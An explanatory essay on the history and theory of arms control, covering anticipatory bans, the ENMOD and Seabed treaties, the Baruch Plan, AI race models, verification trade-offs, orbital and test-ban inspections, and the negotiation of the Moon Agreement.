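Canfil expects control in advance to appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that have reason to suspect their lead will be short.

The worked example shows why the delay matters. With the modest prize, a leader that puts its chances at 0.85 refuses a ban. Some years later its rival carries out a test, and the leader sees that the odds are even. Both states have by then spent the 2 that racing required, so it no longer affects the decision, and the range of odds at which both accept a ban narrows to between 0.33 and 0.67. Even odds still fall within that range, but a ban now means closing laboratories and scrapping equipment, against the wishes of the people who run them. A state that values that loss at 6 will keep racing,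 because its expected loss from the race is 5.

Canfil and the veil theorists differ mainly about whether governments recognise their own ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether she will cause an accident or suffer one is aware of her uncertainty. A leading state sees its own programme in detail but very little of its rival's, so it can easily mistake a lack of evidence about the rival's progress for a lead. Both views imply that a leader that doubts its lead should be open to an early limit. The veil theory suggests that such doubt is normal before a technology exists, whereas Canfil thinks it is rare.

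Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. The United States responded to this supposed "missile gap" by building more missiles. Doubt about who is ahead may be necessary for an early limit, but it can also speed up a race if there is no proposed ban that a government would trust.

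Canfil tests his theory with original data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and new research on two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. The theory depends on what a leading government believed about its lead. A list of agreements cannot show that by itself, so the histories of particular technologies are especially important.

### Weather weapons

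From 1967 to 1972 the United States made about 2,600 flights to seed clouds over Southeast Asia, in the hope that extra rain would wash out North Vietnam's supply routes. It was the first country to use the technique in a war, and it kept this secret, as Canfil's model would predict. Journalists exposed the programme, and Pentagon officials described it to senators at a closed hearing in March 1974 and said the results were limited and impossible to verify.

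By then the government had changed its policy. In July 1972 it renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it later proved feasible, according to Weather Modification History's *The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) Weather Warfare Ban*, which reproduces the treaty and an archival account of the talks. The Senate called for a treaty in 1973. Inside the administration, William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, supported a ban on use in war but wanted to keep the freedom to do research.

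President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed in July 1974 to hold talks. A month later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, took the matter to the United Nations without consulting the Americans. Officials in Washington worried that he wanted to stop civilian uses too, such as clearing fog during a rescue. The two governments settled the text in 1976, and the General Assembly approved it that December by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The convention, known as ENMOD, opened for signature in May 1977, and the US Senate approved it 98 to 0 in 1979.

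ENMOD bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, but only if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and the victim is another party to the convention. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Brief cloud seeding over a small area would probably fall below those thresholds. Mexico and other critics complained that the wording implicitly allowed lesser kinds of environmental warfare. The convention protects peaceful uses and does not ban research. A party that suspects a breach can ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts, or complain to the UN Security Council.

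The United States had good reason to doubt that it could stay ahead. Scientists had shown in 1946 that seeding could change a cloud, and the method needed only ordinary aircraft and cheap chemicals. ENMOD could therefore be an example of Canfil's far-sighted leader, but it could equally be an example of a government giving up a poor weapon. The United States renounced hostile use two years before it had any Soviet promise in return. If it had valued the option highly, it would probably have tried to trade it for something.

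Uncertainty about the weapon may have mattered as much as uncertainty about the rival. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an extract from *Army of None* (2018), in which the defence analyst Paul Scharre counts the ban on environmental modification among the more successful ones. He argues that states may prefer not to risk starting an arms race over a weapon whose usefulness is unclear. He adds that this uncertainty can also work against a ban, because governments often don't grasp how terrible a weapon is until they see it used in battle.

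### Missiles on the seabed

The Seabed Treaty opened for signature in February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972. It forbids parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or installations for launching, storing or testing them, on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Engineers in the 1960s had considered putting missiles in capsules on the seabed, where an enemy would struggle to find them, but such missiles would have been hard to maintain and communicate with. Both superpowers could already hide missiles at sea and move them around in submarines, which the treaty does not cover.

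The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have ended all military use of the seabed. The United States refused, mainly because it relied on underwater microphones to track Soviet submarines. The final text bans only weapons of mass destruction, so it doesn't restrict listening devices. Each party may observe what others do on the seabed, as long as it doesn't interfere with their activities. The bargain closely resembles the one over orbit, where the superpowers gave up bombs but kept their spy satellites.

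Neither superpower had put missiles on the seabed when they agreed not to, so neither had to surrender a lead. This fits both the veil theory and Canfil's claim that limits have to come before a leader is committed. But the agreement would be equally well explained by how little the ban required either side to give up. The atomic bomb is a more revealing test, because the United States valued it very highly and its lead turned out to be short.

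### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. That March a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, a prominent public administrator, proposed putting the technology under international control. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, a new UN Atomic Development Authority would own and run all mining, refining and production of the materials needed for a bomb. It would also supply nuclear fuel to national power plants, inspect civilian facilities and do its own research, including research on weapons. No government had seriously considered giving an international body such powers before. The war and the destruction of two cities had made radical ideas respectable for a while, and many of the scientists who built the bomb campaigned for the plan.

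Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a tougher version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would sign a convention banning atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and then settle the details of control. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

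The two states disagreed over sequence because their positions were unequal. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's terms, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Even a perfectly fair ban would have left American scientists knowing how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists, at least officially, not knowing. In the worked example a ban is worth 0 to both sides, but no ban proposed in 1946 was worth the same to both.

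American officials also disagreed about how long their lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, told the secretary of war in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

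Canfil describes a similar situation. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 to keep nuclear information secret, but Soviet spies had penetrated the bomb project during the war, and the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most important secret, that such a weapon could work. The Soviet government therefore knew a good deal about the American programme, while the Americans knew little about the Soviet one. Some American estimates were accurate, but officials in Washington had no sure way to tell which.

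American overconfidence does not explain why the Soviet Union refused. If the United States had a 0.9 chance of leading, then with the modest prize in the worked example it could expect to gain 5 from a race, while the Soviet Union could expect to lose 19. Both would have done better with a bargain that somewhat favoured the Americans, which is roughly what Baruch offered. Stalin probably rated his chances much higher than 0.1, because his scientists already had the American design. He may also have seen little danger in finishing second, because a Soviet bomb would deter an American one whichever came first. Accepting inspectors would also have meant opening up a closed country.

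Acheson thought Baruch's clause on the veto was a mistake, since no treaty wording could force a great power to accept punishment. Milder terms might have kept the talks friendlier, but they probably would not have produced an agreement, because Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

### When a race endangers both sides

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the plans for atomic control with current proposals to restrict artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at almost all mental tasks. It finds that they face some of the same obstacles, but also points out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of such a system. An American bomb in 1946 endangered the Soviet Union and was an asset to the United States, whereas an AI that nobody controlled could also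 harm the country that built it.

In the worked example, a shared danger of this kind adds an expected loss to racing for both states. Without that loss, no shared estimate of the odds would lead both to accept a ban with the large prize. If the expected loss to each were more than 8, some estimates would. At an expected loss of 10, both would accept a ban if p were between 0.45 and 0.55.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model in which each of two states chooses to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for everyone. Each state pauses whatever the other does if both fear the catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little. At levels of fear in between, the outcome can depend on whether they trust each other, or the leading state may pause while the other races to overtake it.

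As the veil theory would suggest, pausing makes sense in this model under a wider range of conditions when neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. But racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, because cutting safety slightly could decide who wins. In the worked example, a ban is easiest to accept when the odds are close to even. The results differ because the example offers only a ban that both states keep, while the model by Roussel and colleagues lets one state race as the other pauses. Two evenly matched states may therefore have the strongest reasons to sign a ban and, if they can avoid detection, to break it.

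## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Whether a state can break a ban unnoticed depends partly on how much it lets its rivals see. Inspectors could help detect violations, but an inspector who comes to count missiles may also learn where the air defences are weak, and a government has good reason to hide that from an enemy.

### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this problem as the main reason that states seldom limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing to the balance of power that a race would produce. They are usually thought to fail because each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state can reassure its rivals by letting them inspect its weapons programs, and they try to explain why states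 so often refuse.

They argue that a workable deal must meet two conflicting requirements. Monitoring must catch cheats reliably enough that cheating is not worth the risk. It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than use the information to attack or build up its own forces.

In their formal model, one state could arm itself and another watches it. Leaving out the model's discount for time, the first state will keep its promise not to arm if

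(q + m × (1 − q)) × R ≥ q × V − k

Here q is the chance that a secret attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for complying, which the state loses once its cheating comes to light. V is what the finished weapon would be worth to it, compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating and the right side is the expected gain. (Success also ends the secrecy, because the state shows off its new weapon to strengthen its hand.)

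Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 0.2, R is 10 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least 25 per cent of unfinished attempts if the weapon is worth 25, and at least 62.5 per cent if it is worth 40. Suppose also that the watching state's own spies and satellites would catch 40 per cent. The two states can ban the less valuable weapon without inspections, in what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, but banning the more valuable one requires an open deal, with inspections. If any inspection good enough to catch more than half of all attempts would also show the inspectors how to win a war, no level of access catches enough attempts without revealing too much, and the states go on arming.

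In the model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however powerful the weapon and however fast they could build it. Perfect monitoring would reveal any cheating at once, so the watching state would be no worse off than if it had never signed. While both complied, they would save the cost of an arms race.

That result assumes that arming only changes how two states divide a fixed total, so a race always wastes resources. The assumption suits missiles better than technologies that also create wealth. With such a technology, a race can be worth more to the winner than it costs both sides together, as it was with the large prize in the earlier worked example. In that case, even perfect inspection would not produce a ban.

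Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three very different settings, one of which is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recordings that surfaced later, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

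Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear if another country was building one. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

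The last setting is the Cold War, where negotiators eased the problem in one case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such visits to its own factories. By 1987 the two sides had settled on narrower checks. At the gate of one Soviet plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

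The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman therefore chose important cases, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that money better inspections would have saved. The missile treaty also came as relations between the superpowers were improving, so the effect of the new procedures is hard to isolate. And rivals have to want an agreement before they can argue about inspections. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats why adversaries negotiate at all as the first question to answer.

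### When civilian and military uses overlap

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe try to explain why in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so the label explains little, and they replace it with two variables.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian. It depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a laboratory can use the same microbes for a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

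**Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. The more integrated the technology, the more inspectors would learn about things the agreement does not cover. At a civilian drone factory, for example, they might learn how many military drones it could build in a war, and could also pick up trade secrets.

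Vaynman and Volpe then examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They counted some twice because those had changed so much over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| Can observers tell the uses apart? | Integration | Episodes | Expected result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2: long-range rockets from 1970 and space technology before 1970 | Few obstacles to a deal | Limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s |
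| Yes | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Inspections are risky but less necessary | Naval treaties that relied on espionage |
| No | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Deals need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| No | High | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 | A "dead zone" with almost no deals | Failed talks on anti-satellite weapons |

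The nuclear case shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so satellite pictures are not enough to check compliance. But an inspector in such a plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal trade secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no concerns about wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

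Space technology moved from the easiest category to the hardest. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and military and civilian ones were fairly distinct. By the 1980s armies, shipping companies and surveyors all depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove it was harmless.

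Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the growing difference between the rockets and say better spy satellites had little to do with it. Vaynman had credited the satellites in an earlier article with Coe. The rockets diverged and the satellites improved within the same few years, so this case cannot settle which mattered more.

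The study has other limits. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves, rating each variable only as high or low. They hold everything else equal and do not claim that technology decides the outcome. In several episodes, such as hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons not to want a deal. The dead zone also contains an important agreement, the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as support for their theory because states cannot verify it properly, but counting both weak treaties and missing treaties as support makes the theory harder to disprove. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, although Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the data centres used to train AI are visible enough to allow some monitoring.

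### Looking for bombs in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty dates from the brief period when space technology was in the easiest category, and it provides for very little inspection. Article XII allows reciprocal visits to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies but gives no one the right to examine a satellite. According to The Space Review, American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

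The United States normally insisted on inspections and the Soviet Union normally refused them, but in orbit both had secrets to protect. The committee that reviewed American policy for Kennedy in 1962 included the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites and whose existence was secret until 1992. Porteous (2025) recounts in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that defence officials feared what foreign inspectors might learn by getting close to American spacecraft. They also doubted that inspectors could find a small warhead. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that his government was "very wary" of inspections. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on them, and Gromyko soon publicly proposed a joint declaration.

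A ban without inspectors works only if cheating is unattractive or easy to see. American intelligence thought both conditions held. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963) put the cost of a single armed satellite at about $50 million and judged that one or a few would have "negligible military value". A force of five to ten would take about $1 billion to set up and between $500 million and $1 billion a year to maintain, when the Soviet Union was spending about $6 billion a year on all its long-range forces. The bombs would still typically miss by five to ten nautical miles. The analysts also expected to see tests at least a year or two before such a system became accurate and reliable.

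As the treaty took shape, officials argued again over whether the United States could tell if there were weapons in orbit. In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but warned that the country lacked the capability "to verify the presence of weapons of mass destruction in orbit". In a paper that December, the government responded that "a single weapon in space would not upset the balance", and that a useful force would need many weapons and a large supporting organisation, which the Soviet Union would struggle to hide. A February 1967 memo prepared for questions from Congress said that the United States could easily detect satellites in low orbits and was very likely to notice any launch, but that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

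The two sides largely agreed on the facts. The Joint Chiefs worried about detecting a single bomb, whereas the administration thought it enough to detect a force of them. Vance later made the administration's case to the Senate. The February memo also qualifies Vaynman and Volpe's view that early satellites were easy to tell apart, since observers could probably recognise a weapons programme but not necessarily a single armed spacecraft.

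Officials considered inspecting suspect satellites up close. The Air Force planned an unmanned interceptor, Program 922, that might have carried detectors for nuclear material, but cancelled it before it flew. NASA's Gemini crews had shown that they could meet another craft in orbit, but the agency warned that a suspect satellite might be booby-trapped. The administration held that the treaty did not forbid close visual inspection, because it protected peaceful activities from harmful interference and a bomb in orbit would not be a peaceful activity.

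The Soviet tests of a fractional orbital missile were a fair trial of this approach. In the Department of Defense's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), McNamara based his announcement of the programme on intelligence about a series of flight tests. The United States therefore found the programme before deployment without on-site inspection, but finding it did not settle whether the system broke the treaty.

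All this reasoning assumed that orbital bombs would be aimed at the ground. An attack on satellites is different because it might need only one bomb. The American nuclear test of July 1962 damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and almost every country now depends on satellites. Porteous argues that modern sensors have removed the technical obstacles to inspection and that the remaining ones are political. The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), which draws on a meeting of experts in Geneva, is more cautious. It discusses launch-site inspections, close approaches by other spacecraft and radiation detectors, and concludes that no single method is likely to be enough.

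### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on banning nuclear tests, governments could not rely on their own instruments, because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government saw them as potential spies. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the United States was asking for seven.

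Daley observes that both figures reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, not scientific calculations. Science could not settle which number was adequate, because that depends on how many hidden tests would matter and how much risk of exposure would deter a cheat. Suppose that 20 tremors a year look suspicious, that inspectors choose among them at random and that they always recognise a test when they visit its site. Three inspections would expose a single secret test 15 per cent of the time, and seven would expose it 35 per cent of the time. If a state carried out three secret tests, the chance of exposing at least one would rise to about 40 per cent with three inspections and 75 per cent with seven.

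American politics pushed the number up. Dean Rusk told a U.S. Senate committee that the government had consistently favoured a "safeguarded" end to testing since 1958, and that it would submit any agreement to the Senate as a treaty. Opponents therefore needed only a third of the senators, plus one, to block it. They had a legitimate concern that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how hard this would be, so supporters and opponents of a ban could each assume the answer that suited them.

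The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 did not cover underground tests. According to a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), the Soviet Union then withdrew its offer of inspections and said seismic instruments were enough. Undetected cheating mattered more for underground tests than in orbit, because a few hidden tests could help a state perfect a new warhead.

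### How often treaties provide for oversight

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to check what states are doing. At the next two, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues regard the absence of oversight as a political choice that leaves a treaty fragile.

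The count covers what the agreements provide for, not whether states kept them, so it does not show that parties break treaties without oversight more often. Comparing compliance across levels of oversight could also mislead. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that states will leave out inspections when cheating is unattractive or when they can watch one another without help, as the naval powers did between the wars, and will demand inspections when the temptation to cheat is strong. Treaties with inspectors could therefore have a worse record than treaties without them, even if inspections reduce cheating.

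Each agreement also counts once, whether it binds two small neighbours or both superpowers, and the count leaves out every negotiation that failed over inspections. Some treaties fit poorly under a single label. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, provides for visits on the Moon and consultation about harmful interference, but not for inspection in orbit. It is still in force, while the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had some of the most intrusive inspections the superpowers ever accepted, collapsed in 2019.

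## Why the Moon Agreement was rejected

The Moon Agreement was rejected largely because governments and companies disagreed over who would profit from lunar resources that nobody could yet extract, and inspection had little to do with it.

A ban on orbital bombs restricts every state that might build them, but a promise to share future gains mainly burdens the states that expect to make them. If the terms of sharing are left for later, those states can't tell how much they are promising, but they know that most of the countries negotiating the terms will never mine anything and will want a generous share for countries that don't. A veil of uncertainty does little to help states agree when they already know who is likely to gain. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were known to be the two countries that could reach the Moon, even though nobody knew whether mining it would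 ever be profitable.

Unknown terms can also delay an investment that would be profitable on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could spend 10 on a lunar mine and expect revenue of 15. Under future rules it might owe nothing or 60 per cent of that revenue, with equal chances. If it invests now, it gains 5 in the first case and loses 4 in the second, for an average gain of 0.5. If it waits, it can invest only if it will owe nothing, which raises its average gain to 2.5 (ignoring the cost of delay), so it waits. With a known levy of 20 per cent, it would make a profit of 2 and have no reason to wait.

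Under the Moon Agreement, states could end up waiting indefinitely to write rules for mining. They are supposed to write them when mining is about to become feasible, but companies may not do the work that would make it feasible until they have seen the rules.

### Article 11, paragraph by paragraph

The agreement has 21 articles, many of which extend rules from the Outer Space Treaty. It covers the other celestial bodies in the solar system as well as the Moon. Most of the controversy was about Article 11.

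| Paragraph | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind, a phrase that "finds its expression" in the agreement itself, particularly in paragraph 5 |
| 2 | No state may appropriate the Moon by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means |
| 3 | No state, organisation, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place" |
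| 4 | All parties may explore and use the Moon on an equal basis |
| 5 | The parties undertake to establish an international regime to govern the exploitation of resources when this is about to become feasible |
| 6 | Parties report any resources they discover, as far as is practicable |
| 7 | The regime's main purposes are orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and equitable sharing of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration |
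| 8 | All activities involving the resources must be compatible with those purposes |

Paragraph 3 does not specify who owns a rock once someone has dug it up. American negotiators had proposed the words "in place" to establish that the miner owns it, as Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, explained to senators in July 1980 (U.S. Senate, *The Moon Treaty*, 1980). He thought the wording could help the United States, because some governments and scholars read the Outer Space Treaty as forbidding private ownership of lunar minerals.

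The text also does not specify whether mining may begin before the regime exists. India, Italy and other delegations proposed a moratorium, but the committee did not adopt it, and the United States repeatedly said on the record that it would not accept one. Critics replied that a duty to make rules when mining is "about to become feasible" implies that the rules come first.

The agreement also does not define equitable sharing. Paragraph 7 favours both the neediest countries and the countries that did the exploring, which are seldom the same. Owen held that the United States would decide for itself how to share its benefits. The Senate had reached the same conclusion about the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

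In his view, paragraph 5 obliged the parties only to negotiate in good faith over a regime, which might be an organisation or just a set of rules. Setting it up would require a new treaty, which the Senate would have to approve, and a party that disliked the treaty could stay out and go on mining.

Article 18 put the question of a review on the General Assembly's agenda in 1994, ten years after the agreement entered into force. A third of the parties can also request a review conference at any time after the first five years, and it goes ahead if a majority agrees. With 17 parties, that now means six to request it and nine to agree. A review conference must consider whether to set up the regime, but none has met and the regime still doesn't exist.

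### From an Argentine draft to consensus

In 1959 the UN's first committee on space law listed legal problems and placed the mining of celestial bodies among those that could wait. By July 1970 COPUOS had dealt with many of the urgent ones, and two Apollo crews had brought back lunar rock. That month the Argentine delegate, Aldo Cocca, proposed a draft agreement solely about lunar resources (Mayer 2022, *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*). The draft declared these resources the common heritage of mankind.

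The Soviet Union submitted a broader draft in June 1971 and deliberately left out any rules on resources. The United States saw no urgent need for another treaty but did see a chance to confirm a right to mine. In April 1972 it proposed its own text, which called the resources "the common heritage of all mankind" and provided for a later conference on rules, possibly after mining had begun. The phrase later caused much trouble in Washington, but at the time American officials thought it committed them to little more than holding that conference.

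The Soviet Union opposed the common heritage provisions for seven years. In 1973 it argued that Soviet civil law had no concept of "heritage" and that the term could only be philosophical (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026, *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?*). Soviet delegates also said that only states, not mankind, could hold rights in international law, and that nobody could inherit what nobody had owned. In 1976 they rejected placing space activities under any body with authority over states.

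The superpowers also disagreed about which celestial bodies the agreement should cover. The United States wanted to include all of them, while the Soviet Union wanted to begin with the Moon, and Japan agreed that too little was known about the rest. The United States also wanted states to announce their missions 60 days in advance. The final text covers the whole solar system but generally asks for information about a mission only after launch.

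Informal talks in 1978 produced a compromise text, which Austria submitted. The Soviet delegation would accept the term "common heritage" only if the agreement itself defined it, which is why paragraph 1 is oddly worded. Developing countries disliked this qualification but accepted it and gave up the moratorium. COPUOS approved the text on 3 July 1979, with the Soviet Union and its allies almost the last to agree.

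### How nobody blocked it and almost nobody joined

Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel, led the American delegation at that session. He told the Senate that a member could let a text through by consensus without liking it or intending to join. Blocking a text after seven years of talks would have annoyed dozens of governments, while letting it through had few consequences because the treaty would bind only states that ratified it.

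The pressure not to block consensus had grown as the committee expanded from 28 members in the early 1970s to 47 by 1977. Hosenball said delegates were unhappy to see the item still on the agenda and new members were asking whether consensus worked at all, though he didn't think this was a major reason for the agreement.

Fukushima and Akiyama give developing countries a larger role, arguing that they made adoption possible and that the major space powers were compelled to accept terms against their interests. The second claim fits the Soviet Union, which gave in on a phrase it had resisted from the start, but it fits the American record less well. Owen and Hosenball both denied that the United States had been forced into anything. They had reason to deny it because critics were accusing them of surrender, but the American draft of 1972 supports their account.

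The people who agreed to the text were also different from those who would have to approve it. Hosenball recalled no outside advisers on the American delegation and nobody with mining experience. Officials began consulting congressional staff only in the spring of 1978, six years into the talks, so most objections from companies and politicians came after the text was final.

### The L5 Society

One group of objectors was the L5 Society, whose members wanted to live in space. It was named after a point in the Moon's orbit where the gravity of the Earth and Moon would help a space station hold its position. Its 4,000 members hoped to build a colony there out of lunar materials, according to Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*. In 1979 the society hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer, becoming the first citizens' group for space with a professional lobbyist, according to Michaud's history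 of the movement.

On 6 September 1979, before the General Assembly had opened the agreement for signature, Ratiner warned a House subcommittee against signing it (Ratiner, 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). He had been an American negotiator on mining the deep seabed, where governments were applying the same principle of common heritage. He had also represented Kennecott Copper (Multinational Monitor, 1980).

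*Space Piracy* (1980), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, also opposed the agreement. It equated the common heritage with "common (socialized) property" and urged taxpayers' groups and science fiction organisations to mobilise. It counted the American Astronautical Society among the L5 Society's allies, although the former still had no official position that July. In March, L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) reported that five members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had serious reservations about the agreement, including its Democratic chairman, Frank Church, and the Republican Jacob Javits.

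### The Senate hearings of July 1980

A Senate subcommittee on science and space heard witnesses about the agreement on 29 and 31 July 1980. One of its members, Harrison Schmitt, was a geologist who had walked on the Moon with Apollo 17. The Carter administration had no position on the agreement, and Owen did not expect one until the following year. Officials had asked more than 25 companies for their views. About half of those that had replied thought the agreement would discourage investment, and the other half could accept it if the United States attached its own interpretations when ratifying.

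Hosenball gave the most detailed defence. He compared the agreement to the way miners stake claims on public land in the United States:

1. A state or company sets up a station and occupies only the area it needs.
2. The state tells the UN Secretary-General where the station is and what it is for.
3. Other parties may not interfere with it.
4. The miner owns what it extracts but never the ground.
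5. The state reports every year whether the station is still in use, so nobody can reserve land by abandoning equipment on it.

He said these rules together gave a miner the equivalent of an exclusive privilege to work the site, with more certainty than under the Outer Space Treaty.

Schmitt was not convinced. A mining company needs to be sure of reserves that will last for decades, and he asked what would stop a rival from setting up next door and taking ore the first company had planned to mine later. Hosenball answered that a miner would have a de facto claim to the area it was using, and Schmitt replied, "It better be darn clear there is."

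Hosenball addressed the risk to investors by pointing out that oil companies had put large sums into the North Sea even though the British government took half of the equity. If doubts about the future regime did deter American companies, the United States could ask for a review after five years or leave the agreement on a year's notice.

Ratiner testified two days later and called the comparison with mining claims absurd. American law lets the first person to find a deposit claim it. Under a regime like the one taking shape for the seabed, he wrote, a miner would have to apply to an international organisation, which could refuse in order to protect other producers. A miner that got permission would have to share its profits and sell its technology.

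Ratiner did not dispute that the agreement left the meaning of common heritage legally open, but he thought this would matter little in practice, because most of the same governments had spent 12 years in the seabed talks treating the phrase as meaning common property. A Sri Lankan ambassador had said that anyone who took minerals from the ocean floor was taking "my property". Ratiner argued that no board of directors would put a billion dollars or more into a lunar mine while diplomats were still negotiating the terms. He also doubted that the United States would ever withdraw, since it almost never left a multilateral treaty once an organisation was running.

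Owen had already given reasons to expect a different outcome on the Moon than on the seabed. Countries with mines on land wanted limits on seabed production because it would compete with their own. Lunar materials would mostly be used to build things in space, so they would not threaten any country's exports. The parties could also copy Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which divided profits among countries according to how much they invested in the system and used it. Ratiner thought developing countries would never accept that model.

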